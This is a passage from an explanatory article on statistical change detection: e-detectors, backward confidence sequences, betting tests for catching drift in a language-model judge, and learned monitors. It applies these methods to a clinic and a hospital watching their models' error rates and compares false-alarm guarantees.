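This inequality defines an e-detector. If the clinic raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/α, the left side is at least 1/α, so the average run length is also at least 1/α.

If all the gamblers place the same bet, the clinic can update their total wealth without tracking each one: M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × F_t, where F_t is the factor by which the bet multiplies their wealth. With the factors from the CUSUM example, six errors in a row take M from 0 to 3, then 12, 39, 120, 363 and 1,092. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth, instead of the sum, gives CUSUM.

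In the method of Liu and colleagues, the gamblers share one initial unit, so those who arrive late start with very little. In an e-detector, every gambler starts with a full unit. For a guaranteed run length of 1,000, a gambler needs to multiply her unit by at most 1,000 to raise an alarm, however late she arrives.

To monitor risk, the clinic can use bets that are fair or unfavourable whenever the error rate is at most 15%. If the rate jumps to 30%, gamblers with the best fixed bet need about 96 patients to reach 1,000. This is roughly twice CUSUM's delay because 30% is harder to distinguish from 15% than from 10%. The best bet depends on the new error rate, which the clinic doesn't know. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) therefore averages several e-detectors with different bets. The average is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee on run length still holds. For suitable bets,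 Shin and colleagues also derive explicit upper limits on the worst average delay.

### Backward confidence sequences

An e-detector needs a null hypothesis about the distribution before the change, such as an error rate of at most 15%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) instead presents a method that looks for any change in a quantity whose original value is unknown.

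A simple detector uses one confidence sequence, such as one for the mean of all the data so far, and raises an alarm when the current interval no longer overlaps an earlier one. Its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but its delay grows roughly with the square root of the time of the change. After T old observations, m new ones move the average by only a fraction m/(T + m) of the change. The interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√T, so m must grow with √T for the intervals to separate.

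The main method adds a second confidence sequence that starts from the newest observation and works backwards:

1. Compute the usual interval from the first observation to the latest.
2. Compute intervals from the latest observation back to each earlier one, and keep the values that lie in all of them.
3. Raise an alarm if these values do not overlap the interval from step 1.

Some of the backward intervals contain only data from after the change, so a long quiet period doesn't dilute the evidence. The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, which is 498.5 for α = 0.001. The upper bound on the expected delay no longer grows when the change comes later, provided that the forward intervals covered the original value before the change. The delay scales with the inverse square of the change's size, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

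In one trial, the mean of a normal distribution rose from 0 to 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the method raised an alarm 464 observations later. If both means were known, Lorden's formula would give a delay of about 86 observations for a run length of 1,000. Much of the difference is probably because the method has to learn both means from the data. If the change comes after only a few observations, no method can reliably detect it without outside information about the original value.

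With one-sided intervals, the method detects only increases in risk. The clinic has to recompute the backward intervals at every step, which takes a lot of computation. In a version that compares two streams with the maximum mean discrepancy, the total computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest computing the backward intervals less often.

### Monitoring a language model's judge

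*Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) compared a betting test with two older methods on a problem from language-model products. Many developers use one language model, the judge, to score another system's answers. If the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has changed. To detect changes in the judge, Li had it repeatedly score a fixed set of 200 answers that people had already rated. The human ratings never change, so a lasting change in the gap between them and the judge's scores must come from the judge.

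All three methods received the same gaps, one for every five items in a stream of 1,200. The judge changed after item 300 in one of three ways: a real switch to a newer and more lenient version of the model, a stricter scoring prompt, or an artificial reduction in its scores. The comparison used 60 random seeds for each case.

- The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, tested recent gaps at the 5% level after every new observation.
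- The Page–Hinkley test used a threshold calibrated on 60 separate streams without a change, with a target false alarm rate of 10%.
- The betting test, or e-process, limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

The table gives detection rates and median delays for the new version, the stricter prompt and the artificial change, in that order.

| Data and method | False alarms | Changes detected | Median delay in items |
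|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers: z-test | 75% | 73% / 73% / 73% | 130 / 138 / 40 |
| Assistant answers: Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% / 65% / 100% | 555 / 530 / 295 |
| Assistant answers: betting test | 3% | 97% / 97% / 97% | 498 / 370 / 120 |
| Summaries: z-test | 67% | 83% / 83% / 83% | 168 / 72 / 50 |
| Summaries: Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% / 100% / 100% | 550 / 248 / 165 |
| Summaries: betting test | 3% | 83% / 100% / 100% | 555 / 205 / 140 |

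The z-test's short delays are of little use when it raises an alarm in most streams without a change. On the assistant answers, it raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs, which accounts for all its missed detections. The comparison does not show how the z-test would perform if its threshold were calibrated like Page–Hinkley's.

Li writes that the betting test had the shorter delay of the two methods that controlled false alarms, and this holds in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the new version on summaries, Page–Hinkley's median delay was five items shorter, but it detected fewer than half as many changes as the betting test.

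The set-up also favoured the betting test because it saw only 60 gaps before the change, so it had little time to lose wealth. A year without a change could make its delay much longer. Li did not include a betting test with a bounded average run length.

A changed judge can also cause a mistaken alarm that neither promise covers. With the stricter prompt, a separate monitor of the product's scores often raised an alarm although the product had not changed. The alarm was statistically correct, because the monitor's null hypothesis about the scores was false. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the fixed answers trigger an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the product in 10 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in none on summaries. These low error rates depend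 on re-scoring the fixed answers often enough. In a test with the artificial change, 50 fixed answers and one re-scoring every 20 items, the rule attributed the alarm to the product in 48 of the 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

The product monitor also shows how betting tests handle many simultaneous comparisons. Li monitored five scores for assistant answers on each of six topics, which gives 30 tests. To keep the total false alarm probability at 10%, each gambler had to reach a wealth of 300 instead of 10. A version that pooled the topics never detected a drop confined to one of them, so testing the topics separately was worth the stricter threshold.

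### Monitors that learn what to look for

Text can change in so many ways that a clinic may not know what to measure. In October 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, proposed e-detectors that learn this from the stream:

1. Estimate from past observations when a change might have occurred.
2. Train a classifier to tell the observations before that point from those after it.
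3. Use the classifier to give the next observation a score between 0 and 1, and compare it with the average score of a fixed calibration set from before monitoring began.
4. Multiply the gamblers' wealth by 1 + 0.5 × (new score − calibration average).

For example, a new score of 0.9 and a calibration average of 0.5 multiply the wealth by 1.2. The classifier can change at every step, as long as its training data excludes the new observation and the calibration set.

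The calibration average is only an estimate, so Zhou and colleagues prove control of the average run length only in the limit of a large calibration set. In their simulations, the actual run length was at least the target in every setting except the one that combined the smallest calibration set (10 observations) with the longest target (10,000). Their main experiments used 30 calibration observations. The approximation is better suited to a bounded run length than to a test that must stay valid forever, because a small error in the average has less time to accumulate.

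One version of the method uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the data and trains the classifier on the answers. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version detected the change fastest, and it found questions such as whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. A fixed monitor that used a written description of the change was surprisingly slow. For changes in the colour of birds' bills and crowns in photographs, the fastest method averaged the language-model detector with one based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the images.

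The third experiment used notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The data came from the 60 days on each side of a known software update. All the adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones, but here embeddings beat the language model's questions, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the drafts. The questions still helped explain the alarm. Those about unneeded content, including whether doctors had removed it, applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it, and rheumatologists confirmed that the drafts had become more concise.

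These streams were short, with at most 300 observations after the change, and the language-model version ran only 30 times per experiment. Zhou and colleagues checked the run length on streams without a change for the other versions but not for this one, arguing that its design gives it the same guarantee. This argument holds only if the language model answers its questions the same way throughout. A silent update to that model could cause an alarm even if the notes had not changed, which is the problem Li's fixed answers are meant to detect.

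### Choosing between the promises

A bounded probability of ever raising a false alarm suits cases where one alarm has serious consequences, such as withdrawing a diagnostic model or reporting a failure to a regulator. It also suits a trial of limited length, where the detection delay has less time to grow. The bound covers only the first alarm, so if the clinic restarts the test after each alarm, every new run has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

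For routine monitoring over several years, a bounded average run length is usually better, since staff can check an alarm, reset the detector and continue. The clinic should base the run length on how many alarms it can handle. With 40 labelled patients a day and one acceptable false alarm a year, it needs a run length of 14,600 patients. The probability of a false alarm in a given month is then about 8%. An e-detector with the best bet against the 15% limit would detect a jump to a 30% error rate after about 133 patients, or between three and four days.

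A hospital with many models has to add up their false alarms. If it monitors 100 models, each with 100 patients a day and an average run length of 10,000 patients, it can expect about one false alarm a day. If each model instead had at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the hospital could expect at most five models to raise one, however long the monitoring lasted, but changes that came late would take longer to detect. The hospital could also keep the faster detectors and follow each alarm with a one-off test on newly labelled patients. At the 5% level, this test would confirm only about one false alarm in 20. It must use new patients because those who triggered the alarm would make the model look worse than it is.
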